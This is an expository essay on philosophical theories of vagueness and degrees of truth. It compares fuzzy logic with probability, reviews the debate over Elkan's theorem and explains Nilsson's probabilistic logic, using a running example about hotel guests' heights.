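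The Australian philosopher Nicholas Smith argues more directly for degrees of truth. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, reports that Smith calls a word vague if things that are very similar in the relevant respects always yield statements that are very similar in truth. Two guests who differ by a millimetre are very similar in height, so "tall" is vague only if calling one of them tall is about as true as calling the other tall. This is impossible with just two truth values, because somewhere between 1.00 m and 2.00 m the value would have to jump from false to true within one millimetre. "Weighs over 20 kilograms" does jump in this way, and Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, uses it as an example of a precise expression.

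This argument depends on its definition of vagueness. Someone who thinks that "tall" switches from false to true at some exact height, which nobody can find, will reject the definition.

### A boundary nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary, and that vagueness is ignorance of where it lies. On this view, one of the thousand conditionals about the heap is simply false, and nobody can find out which. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, writes that vagueness requires no departure from two-valued logic.

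In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson argues that nobody can find the boundary because knowledge requires safety from error: a person who could easily have been wrong doesn't know, even if they happen to be right. Suppose the way people use "tall" puts the boundary at 1.763 m, and a receptionist correctly calls a 1.764 m guest "tall". If people had used the word very slightly differently, the boundary would have been at 1.765 m and the same sentence would have been false, but no speaker would have noticed any difference in meaning, so the receptionist was right by luck. Measuring the guest again doesn't help, because the risk of error comes from the word's meaning rather than the guest's height.

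If this is correct, John's 0.5 for "tall" can't be a degree of truth. The statement that John is tall is already true or false, just as it is when his height field is blank, but here the hotel couldn't find out which from any measurement.

Critics doubt that ignorance is the right description. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* (Dorr, 2003) considers a glass that is two-thirds full and asks whether it is "pretty full". People don't want to answer yes or no, but their reluctance seems different from their reluctance to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. Someone who knew all the relevant facts about the glass would still not want to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the word's boundary is supposed to depend on the whole pattern of people's use of the word, which nobody can fully know, and that nobody could recognise the function from that pattern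 to the boundary even if they came across it.

Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, see a threat to the view's main advantage. If meanings shift constantly in ways that speakers can't detect, a word might change its meaning between the premises of an argument and its conclusion. Two-valued logic would still hold, but nobody could be sure they had applied it correctly.

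In *What makes it a heap?*, Williamson (1996) attributes much of the resistance to epistemicism to the assumption that all truths must be accessible to us. Without that assumption, a vague word's hidden boundary is strange but not incoherent. No experiment could show that the boundary doesn't exist, so the case for epistemicism rests mostly on the drawbacks of giving up two-valued logic.

### True wherever the line falls

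Supervaluationists try to keep most of that logic without assuming a hidden boundary. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented word, "nice". A number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. This definition doesn't settle whether 13, 14 and 15 are nice, so there is no hidden fact to discover. Someone could extend the definition to settle these cases without changing whether any other number is nice.

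A sharpening makes a vague word completely precise without changing how it applies to clear cases. According to Fine, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable sharpenings of "tall" set minimum heights ranging from 1.65 m to 1.85 m. John, at 1.75 m, is tall on some of them and not on others, so "John is tall" is neither true nor false. "John is tall or John is not tall" is still true, because one of its two parts is true on every acceptable sharpening.

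In the sorites, every sharpening of "heap" has a cut-off, so the general premise is false on all of them and therefore false. But the cut-off varies between sharpenings, so no particular conditional is false on all of them. Fine thinks people mistakenly accept the general premise partly because any particular cut-off looks arbitrary. He points out that this is little evidence against a cut-off, since some exact number of straws breaks a camel's back.

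This solution has the odd consequence that it is true that some exact number of grains makes a heap while one fewer does not, but there is no number of which this is true. Similarly, if John is a borderline case, "John is tall or John is not tall" is true although neither half is. Fine compares this to ambiguity. If John has gone fishing, "John went to the bank" is true when "bank" means a river bank and false when it means a money bank. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both readings, even though neither half is true on both.

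Both Williamson and Machina object to statements that are neither true nor false, and both rely on a principle from the logician Alfred Tarski: "John is tall" is true if and only if John is tall. Pelletier and Stainton set out Williamson's version:

1. Suppose that neither "John is tall" nor "John is not tall" is true.
2. By Tarski's principle, "John is tall" is true if and only if he is tall, and "John is not tall" is true if and only if he is not.
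3. It follows that it is not the case that John is either tall or not tall.
4. So he is not tall, and he is also not not tall, which is a contradiction.

Williamson concludes that every vague statement is true or false. Machina, who already rejects that conclusion, infers that vague statements must have truth values in between. Pelletier and Stainton reply that someone who allows a third status can reject half of Tarski's principle, the step from "John is tall" to "'John is tall' is true". If John is a borderline case, the second sentence is plainly false but the first is not, so the step fails. The argument therefore works only against someone who already accepts the principle in full.

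Adding the word "definitely" to the language creates a more technical problem. "John is definitely tall" is true if he is tall on every acceptable sharpening. Whenever "John is tall" is true in Fine's sense, so is "John is definitely tall", so the second follows from the first. But "if John is tall, he is definitely tall" is not true, because on a sharpening with a minimum of 1.70 m he is tall without being definitely tall. In two-valued logic, whenever B follows from A, one can assert "if A then B". A theorem prover that relies on this rule would wrongly derive that conditional. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, distinguishes two definitions of a valid argument. The problem arises if a valid argument must preserve truth on all sharpenings together. If it must preserve truth on each sharpening separately, "John is definitely tall" no longer follows from "John is tall",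 and the rule holds.

### Counting the sharpenings

Fine's three-way division puts a guest of 1.84 m in the same category as one of 1.66 m, although the first is tall on nearly all sharpenings and the second on hardly any. Counting sharpenings is a natural way to distinguish them. *Quantitative supervaluationism* (Iacona and Iaquinto, 2025) gives each acceptable sharpening a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The value of a statement is the total weight of the sharpenings on which it is true.

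Suppose the hotel recognises 200 possible minimum heights for "tall", one millimetre apart from 1.651 m to 1.850 m, and weights them equally. John, at 1.75 m, meets 100 of them, so "John is tall" gets 0.5. Karl, at 1.79 m, meets 140 and gets 0.7. The hotel's membership function produced the same numbers.

The difference shows in compound statements. Iacona and Iaquinto prove that their values obey the laws of probability, so the values of two statements don't determine the value of their combination. Karl meets every minimum height that John meets, so "John is tall and Karl is tall" gets 0.5, and "John is tall and Karl is not tall" gets 0.

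The philosopher Dorothy Edgington had already argued in the 1990s for degrees that behave like this, which she called verities. Decock and Douven (2017) describe a verity as a degree of closeness to clear truth. It follows the mathematics of probability but isn't a degree of belief, since John's verity remains 0.5 even for someone who knows his exact height.

Edgington's solution to the sorites uses a fact about probabilities. In any argument that is valid in two-valued logic, the conclusion's shortfall from 1 can't exceed the sum of the premises' shortfalls. If there are a thousand equally weighted sharpenings of "heap", each with its cut-off at a different grain, every conditional fails on exactly one sharpening and so has verity 0.999. The thousand shortfalls of 0.001 add up to 1, so the conclusion can have verity 0 even though the argument is valid. Iacona and Iaquinto compare this to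 a lottery with 1,000 tickets, in which one can be confident that any particular ticket will lose, but not that they all will.

In Łukasiewicz logic, the thousand conditionals and their conclusion have the same values as their verities. In the short version of the paradox, however, the general premise is 0.999 true in Łukasiewicz logic but has a verity of 0, because every sharpening has a cut-off somewhere. Verities therefore explain less well why the general premise seems so plausible. Edgington treats the version with separate conditionals as the basic one.

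Williamson objected that an earlier proposal of this kind distorts comparisons. An angle of 30° is more acute than one of 60°, but "acute" is precise and both angles are acute on every sharpening, so calling one acute is no truer than calling the other acute. Iacona and Iaquinto accept that the two statements are equally true and see no problem with this. Guests of 2.00 m and 1.99 m are both clearly tall, and one is still taller, because how tall a guest is and how true it is to call that guest "tall" are different quantities.

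Iacona and Iaquinto say their numbers can be read either as degrees of truth or as degrees of "credibility", meaning how far it is reasonable to accept a statement. They find the second reading better supported because it works whichever theory of vagueness is correct. For example, an epistemicist can use it to represent uncertainty about a vague word's hidden boundary. The mathematics therefore doesn't establish that truth comes in degrees, and they leave that question open. Edgington held that verities and ordinary two-valued truth can coexist as two descriptions of one phenomenon. *Verities and truth-values* rejects this view, arguing that two-valued semantics conflicts with plausible principles connecting verities and truth.

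### Pink, red and small

Fine's main argument against degree theories concerns a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both borderline, but "the blob is pink and red" is plainly false, since the colours exclude each other. If the first two sentences are each 0.5 true, the minimum rule, which gives a conjunction the lowest value among its parts, makes the third 0.5 true as well.

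Replacing the minimum with another formula doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the blob is also a borderline case of "small". Then "the blob is pink and small" should be borderline, while "the blob is pink and red" should be false. If "pink", "red" and "small" all have degree 0.5, any truth-functional "and" must give both statements the same value. The minimum gives both 0.5, which is wrong for "pink and red", and Łukasiewicz's "and" gives both 0, which is wrong for "pink and small". Fine calls such logical relations between borderline statements penumbral connections, after the penumbra, or half-shadow, of borderline cases around a vague word.

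Supervaluations and verities both handle the blob correctly. No sharpening makes it both pink and red, but some make it both pink and small. Epistemicists can handle it too, because "pink and red" is false wherever the hidden boundaries lie.

One reply is that the half-true contradictions aren't so bad. Machina reports no intuition that contradictions are always completely false, and a little experimental evidence supports this reply. Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, describes a study by David Ripley in which people saw a circle at various distances from a square and rated sentences such as "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square". They were somewhat more willing to accept the contradiction in borderline cases, though Lawry calls the results inconclusive. People who agreed with "near and not near" might also have meant only "in between",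 and their agreement wouldn't show that anyone accepts "pink and red".

A designer could also use both of Łukasiewicz logic's versions of "and". Łukasiewicz's own "and", used for colours that exclude each other, gives "pink and red" a value of 0, and the minimum, used for unrelated properties, gives "pink and small" 0.5. This works, but the designer has to know in advance which words exclude each other and choose the right "and" each time. With sharpenings, the designer states the exclusion only once, as a condition on which sharpenings are acceptable.

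Smith (2017) maintains in *Undead argument* that defenders of fuzzy theories have rebutted these objections several times since the 1970s. The objections have nonetheless convinced many people. Fermüller (2010), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, a review of Smith's book, writes that philosophers had almost universally rejected theories of vagueness based on fuzzy logic. The objections don't refute degrees of truth as such, since they don't apply to Edgington's verities, but they count heavily against computing a sentence's degree of truth from those of its parts.

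### Too exact a number

Lawry imagines a witness who tells the police that a suspect is short to degree 0.6, and asks what an officer could infer from that. If 0.6 were a probability, the officer could at least consider which bets the witness would accept. A degree of truth has no obvious equivalent to these bets, and no obvious fact would make 0.6 correct and 0.61 wrong.

Numerical degrees of truth also make every pair of cases comparable, because any two numbers between 0 and 1 are equal or one is greater. Some cases may not be comparable. One reddish patch might be closer to pure red in hue and another in brightness, so that neither is redder than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a further objection to degree theories.

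Smith answers that people's use of "tall" doesn't single out one membership function. Several are acceptable, and no fact makes any one of them the correct one. He calls this view fuzzy plurivaluationism. John might be tall to degree 0.4 on one acceptable function and 0.6 on another, and no further fact settles his exact degree. Different functions could also rank two patches differently. Dominic Hyde instead uses infinitely many values only as a formal device, without committing himself to degrees of truth.

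The rival theories are almost as exact. Epistemicists believe that a vague word has a boundary precise to any number of decimal places, but that no one can state it. Quantitative supervaluationists need a weight for every sharpening, and everyday use of "tall" doesn't obviously supply these weights. Decock and Douven try to fill this gap for verities by deriving them from how concepts relate to one another in a similarity space. Fine's original version of supervaluationism needs a definite set of acceptable sharpenings, but no weights.

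Some conclusions don't require exact weights. Iacona and Iaquinto contrast "a person of 1.75 m is tall and a person of 1.74 m is not" with the same sentence with the heights swapped. The first sentence is true on few sharpenings of "tall", while the second is true on none. The first therefore has a higher degree of truth whatever the exact weights, as long as some weight falls on a minimum height for "tall" between the two heights.

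### Borderline cases of "borderline"

The hotel's membership function reaches 1 at exactly 1.85 m, so a guest of 1.85 m is completely tall and one of 1.849 m is not. This is again a sharp boundary, between clear and borderline cases. A theory with three truth values has two such boundaries, one at each end of the middle category. Supervaluationism also has two, where the range of acceptable minimum heights begins and ends. But the point at which someone stops being clearly tall seems as vague as "tall" itself, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

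Fine responds by repeating the construction. If it is vague which sharpenings are acceptable, there are several acceptable sets of sharpenings. If it is vague which sets are acceptable, there are several acceptable sets of sets, and so on without end. Fine also argues that a single scale from 0 to 1 can't express that someone is a *clear* borderline case. An entry of 0.5 for John doesn't show whether he is definitely borderline or whether even that is unclear.

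Epistemicists can explain the phenomenon without adding to their theory. They hold that people don't know where "tall" begins, and also don't know exactly where their own knowledge of who is tall ends. This is an advantage if one already accepts that "tall" has a hidden boundary.

Smith divides the problem into two parts. The first is location, or what fixes the boundary at 1.85 m rather than 1.86 m. He answers that nothing does, since several membership functions are acceptable. The second is the jolt when truth changes suddenly between two nearly identical cases. A fall from 1 to 0.995 over one millimetre is a much smaller jolt than a fall from true to false. However, the set of acceptable functions presumably has borders of its own, and the question of location applies to them too.

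Iacona and Iaquinto's weights allow a sharpening to become gradually less acceptable, whereas Fine's original theory either admits or excludes it. Iacona and Iaquinto don't claim to have solved the problem, because the weights themselves are precise numbers.

Higher-order vagueness might also be less serious than it looks. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, grants that introducing a category of borderline cases wouldn't make a vague word precise, but doubts that we must therefore accept an endless hierarchy of borderline kinds. For a hotel the problem matters little in any case, because few decisions about beds depend on whether a statement is true to degree 1 or 0.995.

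### What the hotel should store

John's height is 1.75 m on every theory, and the hotel should store it whichever theory is correct. The theories differ on what else it should store for "John is tall". The last column gives the value of a statement that should be plainly false, since Karl is taller.

| View | Entry for "John is tall" | What the hotel stores with it | "John is tall and Karl is not" |
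| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemicism | True or false, but unknown | Possibly a degree of belief about where the boundary lies | False |
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | The acceptable minimum heights | False |
| Truth-functional degrees | 0.5 | A membership function and formulas for compounds | 0.3 with the minimum, 0 with Łukasiewicz's "and" |
| Fuzzy plurivaluationism | A range, such as 0.4 to 0.6 | Several membership functions | A range, with the minimum as "and" |
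| Verities or weighted sharpenings | 0.5 | A weight for each minimum height | 0 |

Two theories can thus assign the same value of 0.5 but update it differently. If the manager decrees that Karl, at 1.79 m, does not count as tall, a system with weighted sharpenings discards every minimum height that Karl meets. John is shorter than Karl and meets none of those that remain, so his value falls from 0.5 to 0. A system that stores only the two degrees changes Karl's value to 0 and leaves John's at 0.5. John then has a higher degree of tallness than Karl until someone redraws the membership function.

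## Why can degrees of belief not be calculated like degrees of truth?

Fuzzy logic calculates the degree of truth of "A and B" from the degrees of truth of A and B alone. A short argument shows that no formula can do the same for probabilities, so a program cannot use the convenient method of storing one number per statement and calculating the rest.

Suppose John's height field is blank and the statement A, "John is over 1.80 m", has a probability of 0.5. "Not A" then also has a probability of 0.5. "A and A" only repeats A, so its probability is 0.5, while "A and not A" is impossible, so its probability is 0. A program that used only the probabilities of the two parts would combine 0.5 with 0.5 in both cases, so it could not get both results right.

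Fuzzy logic resolves the same conflict for half-true statements by giving up idempotence or non-contradiction. Beliefs about a yes-or-no question have to satisfy both principles. "A and A" is true in exactly the same possible worlds as A, and "A and not A" is true in none, so anyone who represents belief by putting weights on worlds must believe the first to the same degree as A and the second to degree zero.

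### What follows from two probabilities

Two probabilities do put limits on the probability of the conjunction. Suppose 70 of 100 comparable guests are over 1.80 m and 60 weigh over 90 kg. At most 60 guests can meet both conditions. At least 30 must, because 30 guests fail the first condition and 40 fail the second, which excludes at most 70 in total. In general:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

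Elkan points out that these bounds are all one knows in general. Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if A and B are independent. If they were independent in the example, the probability that both are true would be 0.42.

The three main t-norms gave the same three figures, 0.6, 0.42 and 0.3, for "Karl is tall and heavy". Applied to beliefs, each t-norm amounts to an assumption about how two statements are connected. The minimum is correct if every guest over 90 kg is also over 1.80 m, the product if height and weight are independent, and Łukasiewicz's formula if every guest meets at least one of the two conditions. A system that uses one of these formulas everywhere makes the same assumption about every pair of statements, including pairs for which it is unlikely to hold.

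The bounds quickly become useless for longer conjunctions. If ten statements each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true can be anything from 0 to 0.9. P(A or B) can't be calculated from P(A) and P(B) alone either, because it equals P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Only the probability of "not A" can always be calculated from P(A), as 1 − P(A).

Zadeh accepted this point about probability. In a 1994 reply to Elkan, he considered two rules that each hold with a known probability and asked how probable the combined rule is. The two probabilities don't determine the answer without further assumptions, such as conditional independence, and he called such assumptions ad hoc and hard to justify.

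### Three properties that exclude each other

The argument about A and "not A" is a special case of a more general result by Dubois and Prade. In the version that Elkan quotes, it applies to any finite set of statements with degrees from 0 to 1 that meets these conditions:

- The statements form a Boolean algebra, which means that they obey all the laws of two-valued logic. Logically equivalent statements count as the same statement, so they must have the same degree.
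- The degrees are truth-functional, with a fixed formula each for "and", "or" and "not".
- The formulas are continuous, so a tiny change in the degree of A can't make the degree of "A and B" jump.

If degrees of belief were calculated like degrees of truth, every degree would have to be 0 or 1. The proof is short if "and" is a t-norm. "A and A" is equivalent to A, and the minimum is the only t-norm that gives both the same degree. "A and not A" is always false, so the smaller of the degrees of A and "not A" must be 0. By the same reasoning, "or" must be the maximum, and "A or not A" is always true, so the larger of the two degrees must be 1. A therefore has degree 0 or 1.

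It matters that the formulas are fixed in advance. Suppose a knowledge base contains only one uncertain statement, A, "John is over 1.80 m", with a probability of 0.3. A lookup table that turns 0.3 and 0.3 into 0.3, and 0.3 and 0.7 into 0, gives the correct probabilities for "A and A" and "A and not A". But if the hotel adds "John will arrive by car" with a probability of 0.7, the table gives a probability of 0 that John is over 1.80 m and will arrive by car.

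Each formalism has to give up something:

| Formalism | All laws of two-valued logic | Fixed formulas | Degrees between 0 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-valued logic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fuzzy logic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probability | Yes | Only for "not" | Yes |
| Possibility measures | Yes | Only for "or" | Yes |
| Necessity measures | Yes | Only for "and" | Yes |

The last two rows of the table list non-probabilistic ways of grading belief. Edgington's verities belong in the row for probability. No formalism in the table gives up continuity, and giving it up wouldn't help with the 0.5 example, which doesn't depend on it.

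According to the abstract of *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, an AI system that calculates degrees of belief truth-functionally will at worst be reduced to only true and false, and at best become "a poorly expressive tool".

### Elkan's theorem

In a 1993 conference paper, the computer scientist Elkan wrote that an apparently reasonable version of fuzzy logic "collapses mathematically to two-valued logic". The theorem started a public argument, and in 1994 the magazine *IEEE Expert* printed a revised version of the paper with fifteen replies, several of them angry.

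Elkan starts from four postulates, in which t(A) is the degree of truth of A:

1. t(A and B) = min(t(A), t(B))
2. t(A or B) = max(t(A), t(B))
3. t(not A) = 1 − t(A)
4. t(A) = t(B) if A and B are logically equivalent

The theorem also assumes that "not (A and not B)" is logically equivalent to "B or (not A and not B)". In two-valued logic, both mean "if A then B". If A is "John is tall" and B is "John is heavy", the first means "it is not the case that John is tall but not heavy", and the second means "John is heavy, or he is neither tall nor heavy". Under these assumptions, any two statements A and B have either the same degree or degrees that add up to 1.

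To prove this, write a and b for the degrees of A and B. The first three postulates give the two formulas these values:

- "Not (A and not B)" has the value 1 − min(a, 1 − b), which equals max(1 − a, b).
- "B or (not A and not B)" has the value max(b, min(1 − a, 1 − b)).

Suppose a < b ≤ 0.5. The first value is then 1 − a and the second is 1 − b. These differ, which violates the fourth postulate, so any two statements with degrees of at most 0.5 must have the same degree. If a statement has a degree above 0.5, the same argument applies to its negation. For example, if a statement has degree 0.8, its negation has degree 0.2, so every other statement must have degree 0.2 or 0.8.

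The theorem alone leaves two values that add up to 1, such as 0.2 and 0.8. If the language contains a completely true statement, those values must be 0 and 1.

Klir and Yuan objected that the proof uses eight equivalences although the theorem mentions only one. They showed that a single equivalence for one particular A and B implies only that a + b is at least 1 or that b is no greater than a. Elkan answered that the condition is a schema, so any statements, including negated ones, can replace A and B. The proof works on that reading. The main dispute was whether anyone should accept the fourth postulate together with this equivalence.

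### Excluded middle in disguise

Dubois, Prade and Smets rejected the equivalence of "not (A and not B)" and "B, or neither A nor B" for graded statements. Their counterexample has t(A) = 0 and t(B) = 0.5. For instance, if A is "John is tall" and B is "John is heavy", John is clearly not tall and is a borderline case of "heavy". "It is not the case that John is tall but not heavy" is then completely true, but "John is heavy, or he is neither tall nor heavy" is only half true, because both of its parts are half true.

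Getting from one formula to the other takes three steps in two-valued logic:

1. Rewrite "not (A and not B)" as "not A or B".
2. Add "and (B or not B)", which changes nothing if "B or not B" is always true.
3. Use the distributive law to turn the result into "B or (not A and not B)".

The second step uses the law of excluded middle, which the minimum and maximum don't satisfy. Zadeh, Ruspini and Yager all made this point, and it explains well why Elkan's version collapses. Łukasiewicz's own "and" and "or" satisfy excluded middle but violate the distributive law, so with them the third step fails instead. They too give the two formulas different values. If A and B are both 0.5 true, the first formula is completely true and the second is half true.

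Ruspini and Yager also thought the fourth postulate was backwards. Under the usual definition of equivalence, the postulate is true by definition, and Elkan's two formulas aren't equivalent in a graded logic. According to Ruspini, the postulates come from a characterisation of fuzzy logic by Gaines, who deliberately left open what "equivalent" means.

Elkan had anticipated some of this. In the 1994 paper, he states that the theorem needn't apply to a fuzzy logic that rejects one of the postulates or the equivalence, but warns that rejecting excluded middle isn't enough. Intuitionistic logic also rejects that law, but accepts "not not (A or not A)". With 1 − x for "not", two negations cancel, so accepting this formula as always true brings excluded middle back. Ruspini replied that this proves only that fuzzy logic is neither classical nor intuitionistic.

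If one accepts only the equivalences that hold for the minimum, the maximum and 1 − x at every degree, graded truth does not collapse into two-valued truth. These equivalences include the distributive laws, idempotence, double negation and De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B", though Elkan thought they allow only "restricted reasoning". Dubois, Prade and Smets also cited a result by R. C. T. Lee on resolution, a common rule in theorem provers that derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". If both premises are more than 0.5 true, the conclusion's degree lies between theirs or equals one of them. Some automated reasoning is therefore still possible, though with a weaker guarantee than in two-valued logic.

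The theorem does identify a real risk for programmers. Elkan replied to his critics that someone might use such an equivalence inadvertently when compiling a knowledge base into a simpler form. A program that did this to the rule about tall and heavy guests could change the rule's value from 1 to 0.5 without any new information about John. Other simplifications can be safe. Berenji mentioned that engineers often compile "if A, then if B then C" into "if A and B, then C". This preserves the value if "if A then B" means "not A or B", with "or" computed as the maximum, or if it is the residuum of the t-norm used for "and". A compiler for graded rules therefore has to check each rewriting against the formulas in use.

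### Later assessments

Elkan's equation doesn't force degrees of truth to collapse to two values under every choice of formulas for "and", "or" and "not". Trillas and Alsina (2001), in *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered*, studied the equation for more general versions of these operations. For example, suppose "and" multiplies the degrees and "or" adds them, with a maximum of 1. Both of Elkan's formulas then equal 1 − a + ab for all degrees a and b, so there is no collapse. However, this "and" and "or" violate De Morgan's laws.

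A reviewer of Trillas and Alsina on zbMATH, a database of mathematical publications, called Elkan's finding an "almost obvious fact" and said his paper is infamous among fuzzy logicians because it won a prize. In *On Elkan's theorems*, Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) gave much simpler proofs and used them to argue that Elkan's claims about fuzzy logic were unwarranted. Klir had been one of Elkan's harsher critics in 1994, so he was hardly neutral, but a very short proof does exist.

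Elkan himself had mentioned a shorter equivalence. Two-valued logic treats "A and not A" and "B and not B" as equivalent because both are contradictions. If they must have the same degree, then min(a, 1 − a) = min(b, 1 − b), and the theorem's conclusion follows. Elkan preferred the longer equivalence because people are more likely to use it in practice. The shorter one shows more clearly that the theorem depends on treating all contradictions as equally false, which Zadeh's formulas were never meant to do.

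Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, also rejects Elkan's argument, but doesn't think this settles the matter in favour of fuzzy logic. Its supporters still have to explain why it is the right tool for vagueness and for uncertainty. These are separate tasks, and defending degrees of truth for "tall" does not justify using the minimum to calculate degrees of belief.

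### John Doe after the crash

An example from the 1994 debate shows the problem with using the minimum for beliefs. De Silva and Attikiouzel imagine that John Doe's plane has crashed in a remote place and nobody knows whether anyone survived. A fuzzy system might assign 0.5 to "John Doe is alive". It must then also assign 0.5 to "John Doe is dead", and taking the minimum of the two makes "John Doe is both dead and alive" half true.

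In an imaginary Turing test, one respondent answers that it is half true that he is alive, half true that he is dead, and half true that he is both. Another doesn't know whether he is alive or dead, but is sure that he can't be both. Only the second answers as a sensible person would.

The example refutes this use of fuzzy logic, but not the use of degrees of truth for vague words, because the 0.5 describes what the searchers know and John Doe is not a borderline case of being alive. De Silva and Attikiouzel nevertheless conclude that machines must use probability theory to draw inferences as people do. Elkan, also a critic of fuzzy logic, thought this went too far because people and machines can sometimes act successfully without formal rigour.

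Łukasiewicz's "and" would correctly make "dead and alive" completely false, but no fixed formula works for statements about different people. Suppose Jane Doe was on the same plane and also has a 0.5 chance of being alive. If such crashes kill either everyone or no one, the probability that both are alive is 0.5. If their chances are independent, it is 0.25. If there was only one parachute and nobody could have survived without it, it is 0. The same problem arose with the hotel's earlier guests, but here the answer could affect how many stretchers the rescuers bring.

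### Is it a watermelon?

Elkan gives the example of a collection of melons in which a watermelon is defined as one that is red inside and green outside. Suppose the evidence that a certain melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. Taking the minimum gives a strength of 0.5 for "it is a watermelon". Elkan thinks the result should be higher, because the two findings reinforce each other.

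Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that probability theory wouldn't give a higher figure either, since a conjunction can't be more probable than its less probable part. They are right if 0.5 is the final probability that the melon is red inside. But Elkan may have meant his figures as the strength of each piece of evidence taken separately. Suppose half of the melons are red inside, but nine in ten of those with a green rind are. Someone who sees a green rind should then raise the probability of red flesh from 0.5 to 0.9, which is also the probability that the melon is a watermelon. The conjunction is still no more probable than its less probable part, but that part now has a probability of 0.9.

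Other replies changed the formula or the rules. Garcia suggested treating red flesh and a green rind as separate reasons to conclude that something is a watermelon. Yager proposed a uninorm, a way of combining numbers around a neutral value. Two inputs above the neutral value give a result at least as high as the larger one, and two inputs below it give a result at most as high as the smaller one. With a neutral value of 0.5, the evidence about the inside makes no difference and the result for the melon is 0.8. With a neutral value of 0.4, the result is at least 0.8.

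This produces the reinforcement Elkan wanted, but the designer has to know beforehand that these two findings support each other. The same formula would be wrong for two findings that only repeat one observation, such as two photographs of the same rind. Chandrasekaran ran into this problem while building medical diagnosis systems in the 1980s. Doctors combined two findings differently depending on the findings and the disease they were considering, so his group wrote rules that specified how to combine them in each case. Elkan likewise blamed fixed formulas that ignore what the statements are about, and added that making all the relevant background knowledge explicit may be impossible or impractical.

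Elkan also doubted that there is a clear line between degrees of truth and degrees of uncertainty. He suggested that the degree of "1.80 m is tall" might be the probability that someone of that height would be labelled tall, given no other information about the person. This reading is close to the voting model of fuzzy logic and has the same difficulty: taking the minimum for "and" can give "tall and not tall" a degree of 0.5 even if no speaker would apply both labels. Anyone who reads the degrees this way has to calculate with them as probabilities.

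## How is probability attached to statements that are true or false?

The probabilities of two statements don't determine the probability of their conjunction, so a system that stores degrees of belief can't calculate with those numbers alone. Probabilistic logic instead calculates with weights on possible worlds, and each statement is either true or false in each world.

### Weights on worlds

Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, worked this idea out for AI systems. His method runs as follows:

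1. List every consistent way of making the statements true or false.
2. Give each of these worlds a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. To get the probability of a statement, add up the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true.

Let A be "John is over 1.80 m" and B be "John needs a long bed". Suppose the hotel gives A a probability of 0.7 and "if A then B" a probability of 0.9. The truth values of A and B determine whether "if A then B" is true, so only four worlds are consistent.

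| World | A | B | If A then B | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | True | True | True | 0.6 |
| 2 | True | False | False | 0.1 |
| 3 | False | True | True | Anything from 0 to 0.3 |
| 4 | False | False | True | 0.3 minus the weight of world 3 |

The conditional is false only in world 2, which must therefore weigh 0.1. A is true in worlds 1 and 2, so world 1 weighs 0.6. Worlds 3 and 4 share the remaining 0.3, and nothing the hotel knows determines how. B is true in worlds 1 and 3, so its probability lies between 0.6 and 0.9. In general:

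P(A) + P(if A then B) − 1 ≤ P(B) ≤ P(if A then B)

If A and "if A then B" both have probability 1, so does B, which is ordinary modus ponens. Some pairs of probabilities are inconsistent. The conditional is true whenever A is false, so an expert who gives A a probability of 0.7 can't consistently give the conditional less than 0.3. Nilsson suggests replacing inconsistent probabilities with nearby consistent ones.

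A designer who wants a single probability for B can choose the distribution with maximum entropy, which adds as little information as possible to what the hotel already has. This distribution gives worlds 3 and 4 a weight of 0.15 each and B a probability of 0.75. The hotel then acts as if half of its shorter guests needed long beds, although it has no evidence for that proportion.

If a measurement shows that John is over 1.80 m, it rules out worlds 3 and 4, and the probability of B becomes 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. If he is shorter, only worlds 3 and 4 remain, and B can have any probability from 0 to 1.

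The figure of 0.86 differs from the rule's probability of 0.9 because the probability of "if A then B" is not the same as the probability of B given A. If one guest in 100 is over 2.10 m, the statement "If the next guest is over 2.10 m, that guest plays the harp" has a probability of at least 0.99, because it is true whenever the guest is not over 2.10 m. An expert who says that nine in ten guests over 1.80 m need long beds is giving the probability of B given A. On that reading, world 1 has a probability of 0.63 and world 2 has a probability of 0.07, so the probability of B lies between 0.63 and 0.93.

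### The same numbers as degrees of truth

Let A be the vague statement "John is tall", and suppose that A is exactly 0.7 true and the conditional "if A then B" is exactly 0.9 true. B is then exactly 0.6 true in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.63 true with the product. In the earlier example of Karl's bed, these figures were only lower bounds. With the minimum, no degree of truth for B fits, because the conditional would be either completely true or less than 0.7 true. Where a solution exists, two degrees of truth determine the third, whereas two probabilities usually leave a range because each is a sum over several worlds.

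Nilsson calls a statement's probability its "truth value" for convenience, a usage de Finetti warned against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) reports that logicians still disagree about whether to call probability logic a many-valued logic. Some, like Reichenbach, do, while Alfred Tarski and Ernest Adams refused to because probabilities aren't truth-functional. Either way, the definition of probability relies on two-valued logic, since it gives every statement that is true in all worlds a probability of 1. The same arguments also remain valid, since an argument is valid in two-valued logic exactly when certainty about its premises guarantees certainty about its conclusion.

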